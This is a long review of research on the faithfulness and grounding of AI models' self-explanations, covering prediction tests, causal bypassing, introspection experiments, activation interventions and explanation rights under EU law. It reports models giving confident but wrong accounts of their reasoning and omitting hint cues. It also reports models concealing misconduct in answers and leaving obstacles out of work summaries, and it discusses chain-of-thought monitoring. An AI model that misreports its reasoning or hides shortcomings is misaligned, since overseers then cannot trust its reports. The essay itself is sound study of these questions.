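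Explanations also reduced the predictors' bias toward expecting the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4 percent of the time without an explanation and 18.2 percent with one. Any text that made the first answer sound well supported might have had some of this effect.

The researchers reply that models' own explanations still did better than those borrowed from other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other models were stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and job level were low for her age and degree. The researchers then asked about a similar employee with a higher degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five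 predictors were right when they used each model's own explanation and wrong when the explanations were swapped.

The explanations reflected a real difference between the two models. But Mayne and colleagues point out that this needn't come from introspection, since a model may have learned facts about its own tendencies during training. GPT-5.2 could have learned that its answers generally depend on how long people have been in a job, without having any access to how it reached this particular answer. An explanation based on that general fact would be enough for good predictions, but it could still be wrong about this case.

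A better defence is to choose inputs on which the true and false stories lead to different predictions. For example, the school method and Claude's two paths should lead to different mistakes, so the true story would give an observer some help in predicting them. This defence fails when two procedures agree on every input, like the two lenders that check income and postcode in a different order. To tell those apart, the observer would have to predict what happens when someone changes an intermediate step, which would make this a test of causal abstraction.

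### True accounts that predict little

An explanation can also be completely accurate and still score nothing. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, nobody could have used it to predict the next choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges this problem and suggests asking each question many times and checking whether the spread of answers matches what the observer expects. An explanation like GPT-5.2's would then score well if the model's answers were evenly split.

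The remedy doesn't help when the observer already knows what the explanation says. If a lender refuses someone who has missed twelve payments, any competent observer will already expect a clean record to improve their chances, so the explanation "because of the missed payments" can be true without improving any predictions. In the study, explanations improved the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 points and that of the other three by 11 or 12. The explanations were no less faithful when a better predictor read them, so NSG depends on the observer as well as the explanation. But the predictors ranked the 18 models in broadly the same order, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any one of them is.

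A fuller account can be harder to use, even if it is closer to what happened. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were better for prediction than the chains of thought, perhaps partly because the chains of thought were about five times as long.

### Nearby cases and strange ones

Overseers often want explanations for behaviour that surprised them, and success on ordinary cases may not carry over. Even within the datasets, NSG fell as the researchers allowed the second record to differ from the first in more features.

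*Would this change your answer?* tests surprising behaviour directly. The researchers ran models mainly on prompts from real conversations, and an AI investigator looked for unexpected responses. The investigator then edited the prompts, sampled new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

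The researchers then asked models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, which had to say whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help the predictors, even though Qwen3-8B had scored 29.2 percent on the dataset questions. Training the models on the investigator's findings made their explanations more useful to weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with the transcript alone. The trained models gave specific, confident accounts that were often wrong.

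One of the examples resembles the experiment in which shoppers preferred the stockings on the right. Researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Picking two shows at random would include it about as often, so there is little sign that its fame mattered.

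The two studies are compatible. A question about a patient lists about a dozen facts that could matter, and an explanation mainly has to pick out the important ones. In an open-ended conversation, the cause may be a parameter name or the order of a list, which few people would think to mention. The investigator also selected strange behaviour, so the second study can't show how often explanations fail in ordinary use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* accepts that an average score may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. It also leaves open whether the results would hold for a model with a motive to mislead.

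### Usefulness and faithfulness

NSG measures how useful an explanation is to a particular observer for predicting behaviour over a particular range of inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* similarly treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, though it notes that simulatability can also be seen as a special case of faithfulness.

A failed prediction can still be strong evidence against a self-report, as it was in the driving dilemma. A successful prediction is weaker evidence, because many false accounts might have led to the same prediction. It is most informative about reasons reports, which often imply that changing some fact would change the answer. It provides less evidence about algorithm reports and almost none about mechanism reports, unless the test also changes the model's internals.

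Anyone who can run a model on a changed input doesn't need to predict the result. *Would this change your answer?* therefore presents its test as a stand-in for cases that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. A good score would be some reason to trust explanations in those cases, provided they resemble the ones in the test.

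## Whether the report must be caused by what it describes

Suppose a bank's model learned from lending manuals that lenders usually refuse loans because of missed payments. Whenever someone asks why it refused an applicant, it gives this reason, regardless of what caused the refusal. Missed payments did cause most of the refusals, so most of the reports are true.

A self-report is accurate but not grounded when the reason it gives for a behavior is correct, even though that reason didn't cause the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025) give a human example in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly guess that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). But their guess comes from the book, not from noticing that they are using the heuristic.

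The standard definition of faithfulness requires only accuracy, so the bank model's true reports are faithful, but nobody can tell them from the false ones. Suppose missed payments led to 900 of 1,000 refusals and the applicant's postcode led to the other 100. A second model's reports depend on the real reason but name the wrong one in a random tenth of cases.

| | Model that always cites missed payments | Model whose reports depend on the real reason |
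|---|---|---|
| True reports | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Postcode refusals reported as such | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| True reports if postcodes lead to half the refusals | 500 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

Both models are 90 percent accurate. The second cites the postcode 180 times, and an overseer who investigates only those cases will find 90 of the 100 postcode refusals. With the first model, an overseer who investigates 180 refusals at random should expect to find about 18. The first model's accuracy also falls sharply if the bank's applicants change. Morris and Plunkett argue more generally that training can't give a model stored facts about how it will behave in every context, but that a report that depends on the model's current state could stay accurate in contexts nobody foresaw.

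### Reports that bypass the state

The obvious way to test for grounding is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett warn that the intervention may change the report by a route that doesn't go through the state, which they call causal bypassing. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have produced the behaviour and the description separately, in which case the description is true and changed along with the behaviour, but doesn't depend on it.

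*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* shows how easily a report can be accurate without being caused by what it describes. After ordinary training on correct answers, models could accurately report signals such as the activation of one neuron at one word. But when the researchers overwrote a signal with a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for signals in later layers. The models had evidently learned to use something else that normally varied with the signal.

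The researchers then overwrote signals during training too, and trained the models to report the new values. This made the reports follow the changes much better. It also made reports on unaltered signals more accurate, especially for text, such as Bengali, that was unlike the English web pages used in training. This is direct evidence for Morris and Plunkett's claim that grounded reports hold up better in unfamiliar conditions, though only for very simple reports. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers that were absent from training.

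Richer states are harder to alter cleanly. Morris and Plunkett initially thought one experiment with Claude had done so. The researcher added a pattern of activations for a concept, such as writing in capitals, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The pattern has nothing to do with injection, so the model seemed to need some way of detecting the change to answer "yes". A commenter replied that the pattern might incline the model to write about the injected concept, and that answering "yes" would give it a chance to do so. In a follow-up, the model could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it had the same chance without answering "yes". The results were similar, which makes the commenter's explanation less likely but still possible.

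### A causal condition for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two replies from Google's Gemini models.

In the first example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan allow that other steps might loosely correspond to something real. For example, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could describe activations that represent those characteristics. They still reject the report, because Gemini was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

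The second reply was about the model's temperature, its randomness setting. Users can change it for each conversation, so a model can't know it from training. When asked directly, Gemini usually denied having one. Comșa and Shanahan then told it to write a sentence about elephants and use that to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature shaped the style, and the model correctly inferred the temperature from the style. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

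Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the condition is too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person then reports a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues would also require privileged access, much as Li does, and they compare the system with outsiders who use no more computation than it does. Hunger, an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), illustrates this kind of access, since people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

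They also repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google, varying the instructions. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, even when it was low. When they asked for a factual sentence, the models nearly always reported a low temperature. In a second experiment, the models judged temperature no better than chance, whether it was their own or another model's.

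The second experiment tests for privileged access, which a grounded report doesn't need. The person with the thermometer has no advantage over a nurse who reads it, but the report still depends on the fever and is worth having. The first experiment is more damaging to Comșa and Shanahan's example, because it suggests that the instruction influenced the reports far more than the temperature did. Even if the temperature had some effect, it may have been too weak to make the reports reliable.

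Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises three further objections. The first is that language models lack a persisting subject to do the introspecting. The second is that their reports rest on public text that would equally support a judgement about another system. The third is that the condition doesn't distinguish introspection from ordinary self-regulation, which many systems have. The first and third are mainly about what deserves to be called introspection. The second has practical consequences, because Comșa and Shanahan themselves point out that one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. If a company switches models mid-conversation, a user who asks "why did you say that?" may get an explanation from a model that never said it.

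### Looking for the cue inside the explanation

An explanation may depend on the cause of an answer even if it doesn't mention that cause. Eftekharizadeh looked for this hidden dependence by running a hint test on small open models and examining their activations. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to a domain expert.

In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. It had a smaller effect on a fourth model, tested later. When Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen the option, Qwen3-8B credited the expert in 6.4 percent of its explanations, and the other three each did so in at most 1.8 percent.

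Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four claims that researchers often run together:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

The cue is *present* if researchers can tell from the activations which option it named. It is *attributed* if they can trace most of an effect to a few components, and *perturbable* if altering those components' activations changes the explanation. It is *causally used* only if the explanation depends on which option the cue named. None of the first three claims establishes the fourth. Damaging any component the model needs for fluent writing will change the explanation, whether or not that component carries information about the cue.

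Each claim therefore needs its own control. In one test, Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the answer's pass into the explanation's pass, which shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the cue named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another pass, whichever option the cue named, so the first shift is little evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

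The strongest result came from Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh found directions in its activations that identified the option named by the cue very accurately, then erased the component along those directions. This shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by only about 0.28 percent as much as changing the cue did, but reliably more than erasing random directions with similar statistics.

Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the option named in each cue and repeated the fitting procedure. The resulting directions contained no information about the cue, yet erasing them reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The result therefore failed a test fixed in advance, which required the control to account for clearly less than half of the effect. The control was imperfect, however, because the scrambling also changed which options the procedure compared with each other.

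The other two of the first three models also failed. One showed no detectable effect, and in the other the effect was about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along its cue directions were about three times as large as the edits in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, and a larger edit might have a larger effect just because of its size.

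Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access to the cue was not established, which doesn't mean it was absent. The failed controls show only that these interventions, at these places and strengths, produced no adequate evidence of it. The explanations could still use the cue through several positions at once, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

Finding causal access would not have shown that the explanations were faithful either. Someone who conceals a motive has to use their knowledge of it to leave it out of their account, and a model's explanation could likewise depend on the cue while omitting it.

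### When choices and reports share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found more encouraging evidence by giving models preferences to report. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five weights for features like noise and price, which the researchers drew at random so that the models couldn't infer them from common sense. The training examples showed which option each character preferred but never the weights.

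In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these stated weights and the weights implied by the models' choices. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its implied weights and the intended ones, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself. Smaller models learned to choose about as well without learning to report accurately. Two of them ended with negative faithfulness scores, which the researchers can't explain.

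The model seems to have changed where it stored the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful version did. They suspect that the model's existing machinery for describing things can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model did not learn to report faithfully when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

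Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could recognise faithful models without reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models, one faithful and one unfaithful, and each model had learned one new character's preferences. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

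As a causal check, the researchers switched on only the parts of each model that mattered most for one task, then tested it on the other. Faithful models recovered a given share of their full performance with 8 to 12 times fewer parts. This suggests that these models' choices and reports depended on the same stored preferences, as grounding requires.

The test separates groups of models better than it classifies individual ones, because the two sets of scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but come from an ungrounded process, like those of the bank's model. The reports also described standing preferences, and the model gave them in a separate conversation, so no particular choice could have caused them. An overseer who asks why a model refused one applicant needs a report that depends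 on what happened in that case, and this experiment didn't test for that.

### Rewording the situation

A report can also fail by depending on something that shouldn't affect it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and added a new requirement. With each action, they described their current state and rated how unpleasant it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

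In some runs, the models had access to a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though the task was still impossible. A tool described only as checking the system's status had much less effect. The ratings fell about as much when the reset tool returned a neutral message, so its soothing description was enough by itself to lower them. Gemini's and Grok's ratings fell even when the models were instructed to ignore such language and report only on the task.

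Szeider holds that a faithful report should stay the same when the wording changes but the functional state does not. The study kept the task's state fixed, but the models were rating their own state. Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed that state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the lower ratings could be accurate. Finding out whether they were would require a measure of the models' internal state that doesn't depend on the ratings. Either way, developers shouldn't take a calmer report as a sign that the work is going better.

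### Checking the concepts an explanation names

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations against a model's activations. A second model extracts the concepts that an explanation cites, and the researchers test whether each concept played a part in the computation that produced the answer. The explanation's score is the share of its concepts that pass.

One version of the second step suits questions that require two facts. To name the country of the director of *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the explanation cites Bergman, the researchers translate activations from the relevant part of the model into words and look for his name. When the answer was correct, the explanation passed this check 48 percent of the time for the smallest Gemma model and 69 percent for the largest. An explanation may fail because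 the model linked the film directly to Sweden or because the translation missed something.

The other version removes the concept. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the researchers find a direction in the activations that distinguishes texts with a concept from texts without it. They subtract increasing amounts of that direction and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. This is stronger evidence than finding Bergman's name, which in Eftekharizadeh's terms shows only that the concept was present.

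Neither version tests grounding, since both examine the computation behind the answer, not the one behind the explanation. The bank's model would pass whenever missed payments had led to the refusal, even though it would have cited them whatever the cause. *NeuroFaith* also scores only the concepts an explanation mentions, so an explanation could get a perfect score while leaving out a hint that determined the answer.

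### Truth and reliance

Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it is caused by what it describes, and they keep "introspection" for reports that are both. This division is sensible. The explanation "because of the missed payments" is true if missed payments led to the refusal, however the model came to write it. If faithfulness also required grounding, a bank could prove by experiment that missed payments had led to a refusal and still not know whether the report was faithful.

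The objection that faithfulness requires more than luck applies to the system making a report rather than to the report. If a translator invents plausible sentences without reading the original and one happens to match it, nobody would call the translator faithful. But the matching sentence is still a correct translation, and a reader who can compare it with the original has no reason to reject it. Readers who can't make the comparison need to know how the translator works. Grounding matters to overseers for the same reason, as evidence that they can rely on reports they can't check.

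A report can be reliable without being grounded, for as long as conditions stay the same. Grounding also does not guarantee reliability, because other influences on the report can be stronger. In the temperature test, for example, the instruction to write something crazy affected the report more than the temperature did. It is therefore more useful to know how strongly a report depends on what it describes, compared with everything else that affects it, than to know only that some causal link exists.

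A report of reasons can be grounded without describing any mechanism. A driver who says she braked because a child ran into the road doesn't describe her nerves, but seeing the child may have caused both the braking and the statement. Similarly, the reports that Atkinson and colleagues studied gave weights for noise and price without mentioning layers, yet they seem to have come from the same stored preferences as the choices. The same seems true of the explanations that Guo and colleagues studied, which mentioned only cues in the text.

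Researchers may still have to examine the mechanism to find out whether a report is grounded. For the bank's model, they could leave the applicant's file unchanged but alter the activations so that the model treats the missed payments as payments made on time. If the model still refuses, now because of the postcode, a grounded report should cite the postcode. If the report becomes garbled instead, the intervention has still caused the change, but in the wrong way, as with Davidson's climber losing his grip.

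## What different kinds of oversight need to know

A rejected applicant, a regulator and an engineer may all ask why a bank's model refused a loan, but for different reasons. The applicant is deciding whether to complain or apply again, the regulator is checking whether the bank broke the law, and the engineer is looking for something to fix. The answer "because of the missed payments" may be enough for the applicant but useless to the engineer.

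### Matching questions to people

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) builds a framework on such differences. In Zednik's account, a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks the knowledge their role requires. Zednik takes a list of roles from earlier research and matches them with four questions drawn from Marr's levels. The "what" and "why" questions both belong to the computational level.

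| Question | Who mainly asks it | What they might need to know about a lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Staff who enter data and read off results | Which date format to use |
| Why does it do that? | Staff who make the decision, applicants, regulators | Whether a foreign birthplace raised the risk score |
| How does it do it? | Developers | Whether it sorts applicants into types, such as "foolhardy" |
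| Where does it happen? | Hardware engineers, sometimes applicants and regulators | Which country's computers process the data |

Zednik answers why-questions by citing the facts that the system's inputs and outputs represent. A score of 0.794 means nothing to a loan officer who doesn't know that it stands for a high risk. Zednik also uses a probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know this, but not which parts of the network responded to clouds.

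A how-question is about the steps a system takes. In one of Zednik's examples, researchers studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network that works out each bracket separately should represent −1 after reading the 3. One that keeps a running total, flipping signs as it removes the brackets, should represent 6, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Probes of the networks' activations fitted the running total better.

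Zednik's why-question is close to a request for a reasons report, but the two can differ, since the tank network responded to the weather whether or not it had reasons for anything. Sorting people by role is also rather coarse. A regulator looking for discrimination needs different information from one investigating a crash, so it is safer to start from the purpose of the oversight.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that the framework leaves out policy-makers and ethicists, along with the value judgements built into a system. In Kasirzadeh's example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent candidate. An explanation might correctly identify the parts of her CV that lowered her score, but it wouldn't show why anyone should trust the prediction. Different training data, or a different definition of the errors that training should minimise, might have produced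 another result. People chose the data and the definition, and a model's account of why it rejected Nora would not normally cover those choices.

### Repairing faults and predicting new ones

Repairs often require the most detail. Zednik describes a network that generated photorealistic pictures, some with patches of texture that didn't belong. Researchers found the units responsible, switched them off and got better pictures. They could not have identified those units from an account of the network's reasons.

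Developers can also repair a model without this knowledge. If a chatbot gives legal advice when it shouldn't, they can train it on examples where it declines. To choose the examples, they need to know when the fault occurs, but they don't need to find a circuit. However, they may not know what else the training has changed.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) argues that explanations of mechanisms can serve both engineers and lay people. Rabiza borrows a method from biology and neuroscience, in which researchers divide a system into working parts, find out what each part does, and then try to rebuild the whole. Researchers at OpenAI did this with the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. They sorted the neurons in the network's first five layers into families and traced how line detectors feed into curve detectors. They then set the weights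 of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan, and its curve detectors closely resembled the original ones. This is good evidence that they got the steps right, because a wrong plan would probably not have produced a working copy.

A part of one mechanism is usually a mechanism itself. Rabiza therefore thinks developers can study the small parts while other people get a simpler description of the large ones. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers divided a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, they could get a coarser or finer picture by changing the number of features.

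Rabiza accepts that even a simple description may require technical knowledge, and that some features match no familiar concept. A coarse description of a mechanism is also not the same as a reason. "One group of features estimates the risk and another compares it with a limit" is short and could be true, but an applicant can't use it. Someone still has to work out which facts about the applicant those features represent, and which of those facts led to the refusal. The advantage of nested descriptions is that experts can check the simple one against the detailed one.

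Forecasting a system's behaviour in new conditions usually requires an algorithm report. For example, someone who knows that an adding machine uses a ruler can predict that it will fail on totals longer than the ruler. Reasons reports have helped observers predict what models would do in similar cases, but not when the behaviour was strange. Similarly, Zednik mentions that the simplified models researchers fit to a system's behaviour are accurate only for a limited range of inputs.

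### The charge of a double standard

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply that human decision-makers could not meet this standard either.

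Zerilli and colleagues point out that a judge who passes sentence gives reasons but does not describe the brain processes that determined how much weight each reason received. Nobody understands those processes well, and people are often wrong about their own motives. A loan officer, for example, may favour a well-dressed applicant without knowing it. Courts and banks still accept reasons from people, so Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard in demanding to see the internals of machines.

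Zerilli and colleagues think that reasons are the better kind of explanation for most purposes. In their example, Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete catalogue of her brain states would not help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. When people ask for an explanation, they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear only the important factors. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should explain themselves from Dennett's intentional stance. Their examples from car insurance include a list showing how strongly each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk, and a statement that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10 percent or less of their driving had been at night.

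Zerilli and colleagues want stricter checks where more is at stake, as in parole decisions, but for people and machines alike. The main exception is that they think a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. One starts from the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A control system relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned and misreported the plane's angle. From the intentional stance, the system believed that the plane was climbing and decided to push the nose down. But this explanation leaves out the faulty design, which let one broken sensor bring down a plane. They also argue that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's wiring.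 Because people control the design, they are more responsible for it.

Their other argument is that some systems have no reasons to give. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values and relies on a combination such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅.

This quantity doesn't correspond to any belief that someone could put into words. A second program could offer an approximate reason, but nobody could verify that it matched what the network computed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the design is available for such systems.

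The Boeing argument shows that people repairing a system need to know about its design, but not that everyone does. "It pushed the nose down because it registered a climb" is true, and it is enough for investigators to know to look at the sensor. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with justifying decisions to the people affected, and would probably accept that crash investigators need more. The argument about dogs establishes less than it seems to, at least for lending, because an applicant could not use a formula like that to contest a refusal. If a lender's model has no reasons that anyone can state, that is an argument against letting it make such decisions.

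### Comparing machine and human reasons

The charge of a double standard depends on the assumption that a machine's stated reasons are about as trustworthy as a person's. This is plausible in the insurance examples, because an insurer can rerun the system to check whether less night driving would have changed the result. But a language model can claim that it would have without anyone having checked. Zerilli and colleagues' argument therefore supports explaining decisions by reasons, but not trusting a model's own account of what the reasons were.

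Human reasons can also become more accurate after a person has stated them. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had been tricked into defending a face they had rejected tended to choose that face later. Colleagues also notice if a loan officer refuses one applicant for missed payments and then approves another with a worse record. A model that starts a new conversation for each applicant doesn't remember the reasons it gave before, so stating a reason doesn't make its later decisions consistent with that reason, although developers could give it a record of its past reasons or train it to be consistent.

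In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but argues that human opacity is safer. Human thought evolved slowly and works in broadly similar ways in everyone, so we have a good idea of what people will do even when we can't see why. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill fears that they could develop new forms of discrimination that plausible reasons would hide.

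The point about familiarity doesn't depend on Hill's most dramatic example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. That example relies on disputed claims about future systems. A lawyer who suspects a loan officer of prejudice knows roughly which prejudices to look for, but few people would have guessed that the names "max" and "min" could cause a model to misdescribe a function. But two copies of one model are more alike than any two judges, so what researchers learn about one copy applies to the other, though it may not apply to the next version.

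Machines are also much easier to test. A bank can submit the same application a thousand times with a different postcode, but a judge who heard the same case again would remember it. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that people have a right to privacy, which might protect them, but not machines, from intrusive inspection. These differences justify asking for more evidence that a machine's reasons are true, but not requiring the reasons themselves to include more detail.

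### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts counted against them. They can then correct a mistake, supply missing information or argue that a fact should not have counted. European law requires something close to this.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law gives people in this position a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to be an adequate explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand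 which of their data it used and how.

The word "actually" makes this a faithfulness requirement, so a convincing account of how credit ratings usually work would not satisfy it. But the court doesn't require a mechanism report, and it rejects a full algorithm report as the explanation for the customer. Zednik had argued that the law entitles applicants to know which factors contributed, not how the system represented them or calculated the result. The court's standard is similar, though explaining the procedure may require slightly more.

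The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This works when one fact was decisive, but it works badly for someone like Clara, whose low income and listed postcode are each enough for the lender to refuse her. She needs to know about both, but if the lender changes only one fact at a time, the result stays the same and she might conclude that neither mattered.

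Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on high-risk AI in listed fields, including employment and access to essential services. The right applies if the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must explain the AI's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to describe the model's internals. The model may not even be able to report its own role, since it may not know whether a member of staff reviewed its advice.

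The date from which people can use this right is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and that Article 86 falls under that date. But a law published in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems in the listed fields until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but until December 2027 a bank could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk.

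### Misconduct and responsibility

A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know more than the main elements of a decision. If the law forbids a lender to consider where applicants were born, the regulator needs to know whether birthplace had even a small influence. This requires a reasons report that is complete about the forbidden facts, which the regulator can get by asking about each one directly. It can then check the answers by changing those facts in test applications, without studying the model's internals.

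Misconduct by an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, is harder to test this way because it may happen only once. Overseers can then look at what the agent did and wrote. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, METR's detector could usually detect that use from the chain of thought. But leaving an awkward fact out of a summary requires much less reasoning, and the decision may leave no trace in the text.

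Assigning responsibility for a decision requires knowing the reason for it and some of the history behind it. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish bias in a system's own rules from bias that comes from its inputs and disappears once someone corrects them. This distinction also helps to identify who is at fault. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant whose file lists three missed payments. If the model refused because of those payments but the applicant never missed any, the fault may lie with the credit agency that supplied the record, or with a clerk who opened the wrong file. If the record is right but the applicant's postcode caused the refusal, responsibility is more likely to lie with the developers who trained the model or the bank that chose it.

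A true reasons report shows investigators which of these possibilities to pursue, but it can't show whether the developers knew that the model used postcodes, or whether the bank ignored a warning. To find that out, investigators need emails, test results and records of design choices, which even a perfect mechanism report wouldn't contain.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to lie about itself or its reasoning. Claude may explore ideas freely before it answers, but its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that drives its behavior. A model can fail this requirement of faithfulness without intending to deceive, as Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1 shows.

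OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose and also asks models to be honest and transparent. It asks them to follow instructions too, but a model can do that without describing itself accurately, and vice versa. For example, a model might ignore an instruction and then truthfully report that it did.

OpenAI has also trained models to confess failures. After a model answers, the developers ask it for a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. They reward this confession only for honesty, and it doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. In OpenAI's experiments, models often confessed to misconduct that their answers had concealed. These confessions are mostly about conduct ("I was told to run the tests and did not"), so a grader can often check them against a record of what the model did.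 When a confession is about a motive, the grader may be able to judge only whether it sounds honest.

A model can also mislead users by leaving out ordinary facts about its work, such as a missing file that kept it from finishing. Every sentence in its summary could be true, and the user would still not know the work was incomplete. If a plain instruction to mention obstacles made such omissions rarer, that would suggest the model could already report the obstacles but had not treated them as worth mentioning.

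### Explanations that people can act on

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. A perfectly faithful explanation can lack actionability, for example because it is too technical for the person who has to act.

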